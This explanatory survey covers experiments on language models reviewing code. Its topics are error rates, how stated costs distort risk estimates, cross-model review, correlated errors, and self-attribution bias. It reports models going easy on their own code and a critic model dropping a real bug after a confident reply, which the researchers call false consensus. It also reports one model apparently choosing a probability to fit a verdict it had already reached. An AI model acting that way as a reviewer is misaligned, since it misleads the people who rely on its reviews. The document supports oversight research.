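A reviewer can accept a wrong patch because it missed the fault, or because it found the fault but thought it unimportant. Guo and colleagues give an example where the difficulty is finding the fault. An issue asked Django to reject values other than true and false in a certain kind of database query. The patch checked whether the value was in the list `(True, False)`. This looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepted 1. A reviewer that tested the patch with 1 would see the fault immediately.

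Guo and colleagues' reviewers mostly missed such faults when they saw only the patch. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted all nine patches with missing behaviour in one set, and the larger GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faulty patches. When GPT-4.1 was given a structured summary of the evidence, with no independent checks, it caught 91% but also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. Guo and colleagues also gave six reviewers the results of the benchmark's own tests. Two of them judged all 122 patches correctly, and the other four made mistakes. The mistakes are more surprising, because the labels came from those same tests and the reviewers had in effect been given the answers.

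Shen and colleagues' reviewers could run code, and they often found the fault. Across all nine settings, they rejected wrong patches 205 times. Language models compared the reviewers' stated reasons with the defect that made each patch wrong. In 146 of the rejections, the reviewer named that defect, in 23 it named part of it, and in 36 it named something else. In some of those 36, the reviewer may still have identified a real fault that the tests did not cover.

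Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, rightly or wrongly, 216 also included something a person could check, either a specific input and its result or a command the reviewer had run and what happened. A developer who doubts such a rejection can try the input or rerun the command, but still has to know what the program should have done.

Reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. Their feedback described the defect in 111 of those reviews and part of it in another 64. Haiku at high effort accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of them. Reviewers that described a defect but accepted the patch may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour, which would often be defensible given the doubts about the tests. They may also have judged a serious fault too leniently.

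Opus named the defect in 23 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and in 36 at high effort, counting both the patches it accepted and those it rejected. Higher effort seems to have helped it find faults as well as making it more likely to reject patches. A person who read Opus's high-effort feedback would have seen the defect in 65% of the wrong patches, although Opus rejected only 55% of them. A project that merges automatically on the reviewer's verdict does not use this extra information. But Shen and colleagues did not code the feedback on correct patches that the reviewers accepted, so nobody knows how many harmless concerns a person would have to read through to find the serious ones.

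The coders judged that 24 of the 27 false rejections across the nine settings described real defects. In 18 of these, the golden patch had the same defect. Another five involved defects outside the scope of the issue, and one involved a defect within it. Of the remaining three rejections, one described a problem that did not occur, and the coders could not verify the other two. The coders were models, no human checked their work, and the two coders agreed little better than chance on whether a rejection went beyond the purpose of the patch. If the coding is roughly right, these objections would rarely have misled a maintainer about how the program behaves, but the maintainer would often have had to decide whether to hold up a patch for a defect that the project had accepted in its own fix.

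## Two experiments on how instructions change a reviewer's strictness

The reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested often described a patch's defect and then accepted the patch anyway. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how much harm the defect could do compared with the harm of sending back a good patch. A project can try to put this judgment into the reviewer's instructions, but two experiments from 2026 suggest that instructions have side effects. One varied how harmful the prompt said wrong decisions would be, and the other varied how much the reviewer had to write. Unlike SwingArena, both gave every reviewer the same code with known labels, so their results are better for comparing strictness.

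### The threshold rule

Suppose a reviewer estimates that a patch is wrong with probability p. If the project accepts the patch, its expected cost is p times the cost of a false acceptance. If the project rejects the patch, its expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false rejection. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false rejection ÷ (cost of a false acceptance + cost of a false rejection)

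If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the project should reject any patch whose chance of being wrong is above 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.1. A patch with a 20% chance of being wrong is probably correct, but the project should still reject it, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from accepting it and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from rejecting it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the project should accept the patch. A company that mainly wants to avoid annoying developers with false findings would choose a threshold above 0.5.

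The costs should change the threshold but not the 20%, which describes the patch.

The table shows two hypothetical reviewers that each judge 100 correct and 100 wrong patches. The first estimates a 5% risk of being wrong for 40 patches, 30% for 60, 70% for 60 and 95% for 40. The second separates correct from wrong patches better, estimating a risk of 2% for 50 patches, 20% for 50, 80% for 50 and 98% for 50. Both reviewers' estimates are accurate, so, for example, 5% of the patches given a 5% risk are wrong.

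| Reviewer | Threshold | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Total cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| First | 0.1 | 2 | 62 | 80 |
| Second | 0.5 | 11 | 11 | 110 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 51 | 60 |

Lowering the first reviewer's threshold prevents 18 false acceptances but causes 42 more false rejections. The second reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first at either threshold. Rejecting everything would cost 100, so a low threshold saves the project money here only because both reviewers can identify some patches that are almost certainly correct.

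### Stating the costs changed the risk estimates

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers keep the risk estimate separate from the consequences of a wrong decision. They took 360 issues from Python projects, each with one patch that had passed the benchmark's tests and one that had failed. An agent running Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, wrote all 720 patches. The reviewers were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex, all current in mid-2026.

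The reviewers saw the issue, the patch and the code within 40 lines of each change, but could not run or search anything. They also saw a WARNING or CLEAR label based on a failure score from a separate model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Kudum and colleagues call the monitor. The label was weak evidence, since on the 200 issues kept for testing, 55% of the failing patches and 35% of the passing ones had a WARNING label.

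Each reviewer judged the 400 test patches under two versions of the prompt, giving a probability of failure and a verdict for each patch. One version set the penalty for both kinds of error at 1 and stated a rejection threshold of 0.5. The other set the penalty for a false acceptance at 10 and stated the matching threshold of about 0.09. Everything else was identical.

As a check, Kudum and colleagues also lowered the stated share of patches that fail from 50% to 10%. The risk estimates fell, as they should, by 9 to 24 percentage points on average. The estimates also changed when the costs changed, which they should not have done. The table gives the average size of the change, ignoring direction, and the net change, which comes from a smaller set of comparisons. The last two columns give the average cost per issue under the 10-to-1 costs. Rejecting both patches for every issue would cost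 1.

| Reviewer | Size of change in risk | Net change in risk | Cost of the reviewer's own verdicts | Cost when code applies the 0.09 threshold to the equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 points | −6.8 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 13.6 points | +0.1 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 16.9 points | −7.9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 points | −9.6 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

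The first column overstates the effect of the costs, because a model's estimate also varies when it answers the same prompt twice. In a set of repeated reviews, GPT-5.5's estimates moved by 10.5 points when the prompt stayed the same and by 15.4 points when the costs changed. Subtracting this variation leaves an effect of about 2 to 7 points, depending on the model, and DeepSeek's 2 points could be chance.

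The net changes are better evidence, since random variation should mostly cancel out. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 all gave lower risk estimates on average when a false acceptance had worse consequences, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three drops. A lower estimate makes a reviewer more likely to accept a patch, so the drop partly offsets the effect of the lower threshold.

When the monitor's label was CLEAR and the prompt stated 10-to-1 costs, Mistral's estimate was exactly the printed threshold in 37 of 80 cases, and it rejected the patch in all 37. It never gave that number when the prompt stated equal costs. Mistral may have copied the number, or it may have decided to reject and then chosen a number that fitted. The experiment does not show which happened. It also does not show whether the costs or the printed threshold caused the wider shifts, because both always changed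 together.

All four reviewers did worse under the 10-to-1 penalties than a reviewer that rejects everything. GPT-5.5's penalty of 3.74 means it accepted between 27% and 37% of the failing patches, even though the prompt penalized accepting a failing patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one. It did apply the threshold, since 97% of its verdicts followed from its own estimates of the chance that a patch would fail, but those estimates were too low.

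When code applied the 0.09 threshold to the estimates from the equal-cost prompt, costs fell for every reviewer, which is good evidence that the 10-to-1 prompt had made the estimates worse for this purpose. But costs fell because the code accepted at most 2.25% of patches. No reviewer had a lower cost than rejecting every patch would have had.

Other models have trouble applying a threshold as well as estimating the probability of being correct. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that a stated threshold barely affected whether several open models chose to answer, even when the prompt supplied that probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models used different thresholds depending on whether the prompt described a threshold, a penalty for each type of error or a bet, although all three called for the same decisions. A project that needs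 a particular threshold is therefore safer applying it in code.

### Keeping the costs out of the reviewer's prompt

Kudum and colleagues' alternative divides the work into separate steps. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing any costs, threshold or monitor label. Code then combines its estimate with the monitor's score:

combined risk = σ(β₀ + β₁ × reviewer's log-odds + β₂ × monitor's log-odds)

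Log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and σ converts the result back into a probability. Kudum and colleagues chose the three β values using 160 issues, then tested the system on the other 200, which came from different projects. Finally, code applies the threshold, so a project can change its costs without rerunning the reviewer.

The table shows the errors at equal costs, calculated from the published costs and acceptance rates. There were 200 failing and 200 passing patches.

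| Estimate used | Failing accepted, reviewer alone | Passing rejected, reviewer alone | Failing accepted, with monitor | Passing rejected, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 74 | 123 | 108 | 52 |
| Grok | 100 | 72 | 106 | 58 |
| Mistral | 107 | 75 | 120 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88 | 51 | 84 | 54 |

Adding the monitor reduced total errors for all four reviewers, though only from 139 to 138 for GPT-5.5. The other three rejected fewer good patches with the monitor but accepted more bad ones, which is a poor trade-off for a project where keeping out bad patches matters most. The monitor alone made 166 errors, fewer than the combination of the monitor and Mistral. DeepSeek's estimates had contributed almost nothing, since its 197 errors are about as many as random guessing would produce.

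The modular system compares less favourably with the original one-prompt design. When both kinds of error counted equally, the one-prompt reviewers made 193, 161, 168 and 141 errors, in the same order as the table. The modular system made 160, 164, 170 and 138, so it clearly helped only DeepSeek. It also had more information, because it used the monitor's full score while the one-prompt reviewers saw only a label.

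A separate test gave both methods the same label and the same stated reliability. If a warning is 80% reliable, it should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which raises a 20% risk to 50%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, doing this calculation in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to do it. This result seems to support the modular design more convincingly than the error counts do.

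When accepting a failing patch was penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one, the modular system rejected every patch. It never estimated the chance of failure at below 9%, roughly the cutoff for accepting a patch. It therefore avoided the heavy penalties of the one-prompt reviewers but was useless for approving code. This strictness was a reasonable response to weak evidence rather than a bias against good patches. Half the patches in the experiment failed, and a system equally able to tell good patches from bad might safely accept some from a submitter whose patches failed less often.

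The stated costs were meant to change only strictness, but they also changed the estimates the verdicts were based on. The average squared error of the estimates rose from about 0.25 to 0.28. A reviewer that always estimated 50% would score 0.25, so the estimates had little value even before the change. Squared error depends on both discrimination and how well the probabilities match actual failure rates, so it does not show which of the two got worse. The monitor improved discrimination for the three weaker reviewers because it supplied new information about the patches.

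### Rejecting correct programs

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) varied how much its instructions asked reviewers to write, and did not mention costs. It used more than 700 short Python tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The reviewers saw only the task description and one program, which they could not run. The models, all old by late 2026, were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Small 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

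The direct prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. A second prompt also asked for an explanation. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares the direct and full prompts on HumanEval. We calculated d′ (discrimination) and c (strictness; more negative is stricter) from the published rates, using a standard correction because GPT-4o accepted no buggy programs under the full prompt.

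| Model | Prompt | Buggy accepted | Correct rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 2% | 26% | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 0% | 73% | 2.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemini | Direct | 9% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | Full | 5% | 34% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Claude | Direct | 2% | 26% | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Claude | Full | 1% | 36% | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | Direct | 17% | 57% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Llama | Full | 6% | 84% | 0.5 | −1.3 |
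| Mistral | Direct | 7% | 36% | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Mistral | Full | 5% | 49% | 1.7 | −0.8 |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct HumanEval programs under the direct prompt, and all became stricter under the full prompt. Their ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones changed little or got worse, so the extra instructions mostly made the models more likely to reject programs, whether correct or not. On MBPP, the models rejected 35% to 75% of correct programs under the direct prompt and 40% to 88% under the full prompt.

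With GPT-4o on HumanEval, the full prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 more false rejections, or about 19 for each bug caught. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a buggy program did more than about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Half of the programs were buggy, and a project with rarer bugs would have more false rejections for each bug caught.

*Beyond Accuracy* found a similar trade-off when five models checked recommendations against a list of criteria. Adding a detailed account of how another model had supposedly verified the recommendation raised false rejections from 39% to 60%, while the models' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones stayed roughly the same. The change was worthwhile only if a missed error was about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. A submitter's description of its own checks might also change how strict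 a code reviewer is, although these tasks involved restaurants rather than code.

When Mistral had to explain its verdict but not fix the program, it accepted more buggy HumanEval programs (15%, up from 7%) and rejected slightly fewer correct ones, so asking for more text does not always make a model stricter. The request for a fix may matter more than the length of the prompt. The model writes the fix after giving its verdict, so writing it cannot have helped the model decide, but the request may suggest that the program is faulty.

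An earlier experiment, in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested two prompts that fit this explanation. The first asked models to list the requirements and check each one. The second asked them to describe the required and actual behaviour separately and then compare them. Neither asked for a fix. The second prompt cut the share of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o rejected from 48% to 15%, but the first raised the share it rejected on MBPP from 36% to 52%. The experiment included no buggy programs, so the improvements could be due to leniency.

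The rates are also unstable, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any one percentage. GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval programs under the direct prompt in the 2025 experiment but 26% in the 2026 experiment. Within the 2026 paper, reruns of the full prompt differ from the main results by up to 12.5 points.

### Whether the stated reasons were sound

When a model rejects a correct program, its main objection is usually false. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for such rejections. In 48%, the model claimed that the algorithm was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the task. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as using `<` instead of `≤`, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Someone who could not check the code would have no easy way to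 dismiss most of these objections.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found some of the same problems. Misunderstood code caused 19% of the false rejections it examined. Models also objected to parts of Java's standard library because the excerpt didn't include their definitions. But in a few cases the rejection was right and the tests had missed a real fault.

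Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. Clear contradictions were uncommon. GPT-4o had 61, and in 93% of them it rejected a program while describing it as correct. Gemini had 147, and in 88% of them it accepted a program while describing a fault.

When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanation matched the recorded symptom in more than 90% of cases but the recorded bug type in only 38% to 75%. Matching the symptom is easy, because "gives the wrong output" fits most bugs. The bug-type score may be too strict. In one example, a program that counts digits stops its loop when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified that condition, but the evaluation counted it as a mismatch because the explanation described the bug as missing logic, while the recorded type was a wrong value.

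The same explanation contains an error that the symptom score doesn't reflect. It describes the loop as stopping too early for the input 11223305. But if each pass removes the last digit, as the explanation implies, the number never equals 12 and the program runs forever. A developer would still have found the faulty line quickly, which probably matters more than whether the category was right.

Jin and Chen's remedy was to test the model's proposed fix. When a model rejected a program, their filter ran both the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. The filter changed the verdict to accept if only the original passed, or if both versions passed and behaved the same. It kept the rejection if only the fix passed.

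On HumanEval, the filter cut false rejections from an average of 55% to 16%, while false acceptances rose by at most about two points for any model. Unlike the longer prompts, it greatly improved discrimination between correct and incorrect programs, because it had access to the benchmark's tests, which the correct programs were written to pass. In everyday review, the existing tests may not cover the new behaviour at all, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

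### Why some reviewers reject too much and others accept too much

Jin and Chen's models rejected a quarter or more of the correct programs, while the Claude reviewers with tools rejected 6% to 20% of correct patches and accepted at least 45% of wrong ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to a single cause.

Tools probably matter, because a reviewer that can run the code can test a suspected boundary error and drop the objection if the result is right. Jin and Chen's models had no tools and had to decide on suspicion alone. But a lack of tools does not always lead to over-rejection. GPT-5.5 had none in Kudum and colleagues' experiment and still accepted more than a quarter of the failing patches under the 10-to-1 costs.

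The prompts also set different standards. Shen and colleagues told the reviewer to reject only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, so it could overlook a small fault. Jin and Chen asked whether the code satisfied the requirement, so a model could reject the code over any gap it imagined.

The type of code could have a similar effect. When a short function has only a brief description, a reviewer may question how it handles inputs that the description does not mention, and 14% of the false objections were invented requirements. A patch to a large project also has unstated requirements, but the surrounding code and existing tests often show what they are.

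How the researchers obtained the wrong examples mainly affects false acceptances. Jin and Chen altered correct programs to make buggy ones, and many of the bugs were apparently easy to spot. Kudum and colleagues used an agent's real attempts that had failed the tests. Shen and colleagues used wrong patches that had already passed the benchmark's tests, which removed the most obvious failures. An equally strict reviewer would therefore accept fewer wrong examples in Jin and Chen's experiment than in Shen and colleagues'. The use of older models may also explain some of the false rejections, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, rejected more correct MBPP programs than Gemini 2.0 Flash did under every prompt.

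## Claude reviewing Codex, Codex reviewing Claude, and a third model checking the review

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has a commercial interest in how people see the alternatives.

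Of the respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, so many reviewers probably rely on the model's review. A team that doesn't trust a model to review its own code could have a different model review it, or have another model check the review.

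### Swapping the submitter and the reviewer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues tested every pairing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. They chose problems published after the models' training data ended so that neither model could have memorized the solutions. Each solution is a single Python file, which makes the task much simpler than patching a large project.

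The submitter was told to write a complete program and to put correctness ahead of speed. The reviewer received the problem and the draft and was told to look for bugs, wrong logic, missing edge cases and inefficiencies, but it could not run anything. It then had to return a whole program, either the original if it was correct or "an improved version" if not.

The outcome was whether the final program passed the hidden tests. A fix is a failing draft that passes after review, and a regression is a passing draft that fails after review. The reviewer never gives a verdict, so these results are not comparable with false acceptance and false rejection rates. A reviewer that finds a fault but repairs it badly is not credited with a fix, and one that wrongly suspects a correct draft causes no regression if its rewrite also passes.

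| Submitter | Reviewer | Passing before review | Passing after review | Fixes | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 (71.6%) | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 (71.6%) | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |

Review helped Codex's drafts but not Claude's. Claude repaired 26 of Codex's 33 failing drafts, and Codex repaired 21. Each reviewer repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts, but Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working drafts, while Claude broke three. Codex's review therefore lowered the share of Claude's drafts that worked from 91.4% to 82.8%, a drop just large enough to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

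The gain seems to depend more on the reviewer's strength than on whether it is a different model. Codex's review of its own drafts added 15 passing programs, compared with 21 from Claude's review. When the reviewer was a different but weaker model, review made the results worse. Xiang and colleagues tested only two models, so they could not separate the effect of the reviewer's strength from the effect of using a different model. That would take several reviewers of similar ability, some related to the model that wrote the code and some not.

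The reviewer may also have solved the problem again instead of reviewing the draft. Claude working alone passed slightly more problems than Claude reviewing Codex, and cost 23 cents per problem instead of 44. A team with access to both models would therefore have done better to give Claude the problem directly. No model in the experiment made a second attempt without seeing the draft, so the results do not show how much the draft helped.

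Some of the fixes did not correct bugs. In one example, Claude only removed formatting marks around Codex's program so that the evaluator could read it. Xiang and colleagues do not report how many fixes were like this. If there were many, Codex's drafts were better than 71.6% suggests, and review added less than it appears to.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude makes small repairs while Codex discards working designs. In one problem, Codex replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. But they did not count rewrites, and their own table lists the small repair they credit to Claude as Codex reviewing itself. The prompt may contribute to the rewrites because it requires the reviewer to produce a program every time. They propose asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene.

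Codex reviewing Claude is the pairing closest to oversight of a more capable system, and it had the worst result. A project with good tests could run them on both versions and keep the original when the reviewer's rewrite fails. Otherwise, someone would have to decide whether to trust the original or the rewrite.

### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses 40% of the faults that got past the first, so together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still miss 40% together. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, and a correlation of ρ between their misses:

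share of faults that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a miss rate of 40%, a correlation of 0.3 gives 23% and a correlation of 0.6 gives 30%.

Independence also increases the share of correct patches rejected when either reviewer can block a patch. If each reviewer rejects 10% of correct patches, two independent reviewers together reject 19%, compared with 10% for two reviewers that make identical mistakes.

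In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. In one round of reviews, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. The two models missed 65 of the same errors. They would have shared about 54 misses if their misses had been independent and 86 if they had overlapped completely, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

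In Shen and colleagues' Django experiment, the misses of two Claude models, Haiku at high effort and Opus at medium effort, overlapped more, with a correlation of nearly 0.6. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but one would expect a difference in this direction if models from the same developer share more blind spots.

Song also found that one Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review caught 57% of the errors, while two Claude reviews caught 43%. But on the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a gap that chance could explain. As in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from adding a better reviewer.

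These figures are rough. The three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best round. A program determined which errors each review had found, mainly by comparing line numbers and keywords, and nobody checked the results by hand.

A different model can also introduce its own misunderstandings. About 9% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist.

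### How similar models' mistakes are

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models favour answers from models that make similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. The paper's measure, CAPA, corrects for chance agreement as the kappa used for expert raters does, but defines it as the agreement expected between two unrelated models with the same accuracies. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it uses the probability each model gives to each option.

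Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The link remained after they controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67%, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%.

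A likely reason is that a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same answer. In code review, a model that misunderstands Python's `$` would approve the username bug in its own patch and in a patch by another model that shares the misunderstanding.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. If this continues, a reviewer from another company will become less independent as models improve. However, both results come mainly from multiple-choice questions and older models. A patch can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so mistakes in code may overlap less.

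Taking a vote among models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a common wrong answer.

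### Whether models go easy on their own code

A model may also judge its own code more leniently in the conversation where it wrote the code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the chance that a random passing patch gets a higher rating than a random failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when models rated their patches in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated a patch later in the conversation where they had written it, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply.

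In the case that Khullar and colleagues plot, GPT-5's ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches, which is more dangerous than a rise for correct ones. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. Starting a new session should therefore remove much of this bias with almost no effort, but it cannot correct a misunderstanding that the model has in both sessions. The score of 0.99 is also much better than reviewers achieve on patches that look plausible but are wrong, probably because many of the failing patches here had more obvious faults.

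There is less evidence that models prefer their own code when they do not know who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. When only one solution included a written description of what the code does, Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. After the researchers made the code's style uniform, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a similar result for four models revising text to meet checkable instructions.

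Using a different model can still help, because avoiding self-preference is only one possible benefit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by a model from another family often improved results more than self-checking. Stronger models were better than weaker ones at checking other families' answers but worse at checking their own. Claude fits this pattern in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, where it greatly improved Codex's results and left its own unchanged. But in *Accepted but Wrong*, models' tests accepted slightly fewer wrong repairs from the same model than from other models. SwingArena's self-play scores do not resolve this, because they do not count wrong patches. The benefit probably varies with the task and the pair of models.

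### A critic that checks the review

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, adds a critic to check the reviewer. The main agent writes a program, and the reviewer lists its faults. The critic then checks whether each fault is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The reviewer responds, and the two continue until they agree or reach five rounds. The main agent edits the program only after this exchange ends, and then the process starts again. Unlike in debate, no judge decides between the reviewer and the critic.

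All three roles used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the method adds another session but not a different model. Qiu and Gill compared it with simpler methods and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reports. They tested the methods on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 100 real pull requests and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For the pull requests, GPT-5.2 compared the reviews with human reviewers' comments. The F1 score combines the share of the model's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the model found.

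| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench | Match with human comments (F1) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-critique | 1 | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 0.457, or 0.533 with revised prompts | 75.2% |

One or two ordinary reviews did not improve results on LiveCodeBench, much like Claude's review of its own drafts in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. The critic appears to have helped, but its lead over MARS is only about five problems, which could be due to chance. Qiu and Gill report 85% for MARS elsewhere in the paper, instead of 82%, which would make the lead smaller.

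On the pull requests, the original version did worse than a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another case, the critic endorsed most of the reviewer's doubtful objections and added one of its own. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. Someone who reads only the final review would think that two reviewers had checked the code and agreed.

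To fix this, Qiu and Gill made disagreements more specific. The critic must agree, cite code that contradicts an objection, or say that it has a concern but no contradicting code. In the last case, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the objection or drop it. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. But Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and appear to have tested them on the same 100 pull requests, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. A review can also correctly identify a fault that the human reviewers did not mention.

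On SWE-bench Verified, the method solved 18 more tasks than the agent working alone and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, plotting software lost its display settings after a reset. The reviewer at first missed the cause, but the critic pointed it out. The agent then changed the reset itself, while the other methods tried to restore the settings afterwards and failed the tests. Qiu and Gill attribute a failure in another task to a speculative question from the reviewer. The critic did not dismiss the question, and it led the agent to add an unrequested feature. Qiu and Gill did not test whether a single agent using the same number of tokens would have done as well.

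### What agreement among models proves

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a much larger false consensus. More than 80 agents, including all ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw was a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. An attacker exploits this kind of flaw by sending many altered copies of an encrypted message and learning about its contents from how the program responds. The attack works only if the response reveals whether the padding, the filler inside the encrypted part, is valid.

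The agents assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key. The wrong key fails a later check, so the response looks the same as for invalid padding. Another agent, in a fresh session, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which refuted the claim.

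Many approvals can add little evidence that a patch is correct if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose 80% of patches are correct, and each reviewer accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. After one acceptance, a patch has a 90% chance of being correct. Two independent acceptances raise this to 95%, and ten raise it above 99.9%. If the reviewers always give the same verdict, ten acceptances leave it at 90%. A project can't tell which case applies from the number of reviewers, so it would have to measure how often they miss the same known faults.

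Agreement between the models is reasonable evidence against random slips, such as one reviewer overlooking a line, but weak evidence against a misconception they share. Disagreement can be more useful to a person, because at least one model must be wrong and the dispute gives them a specific claim to check.

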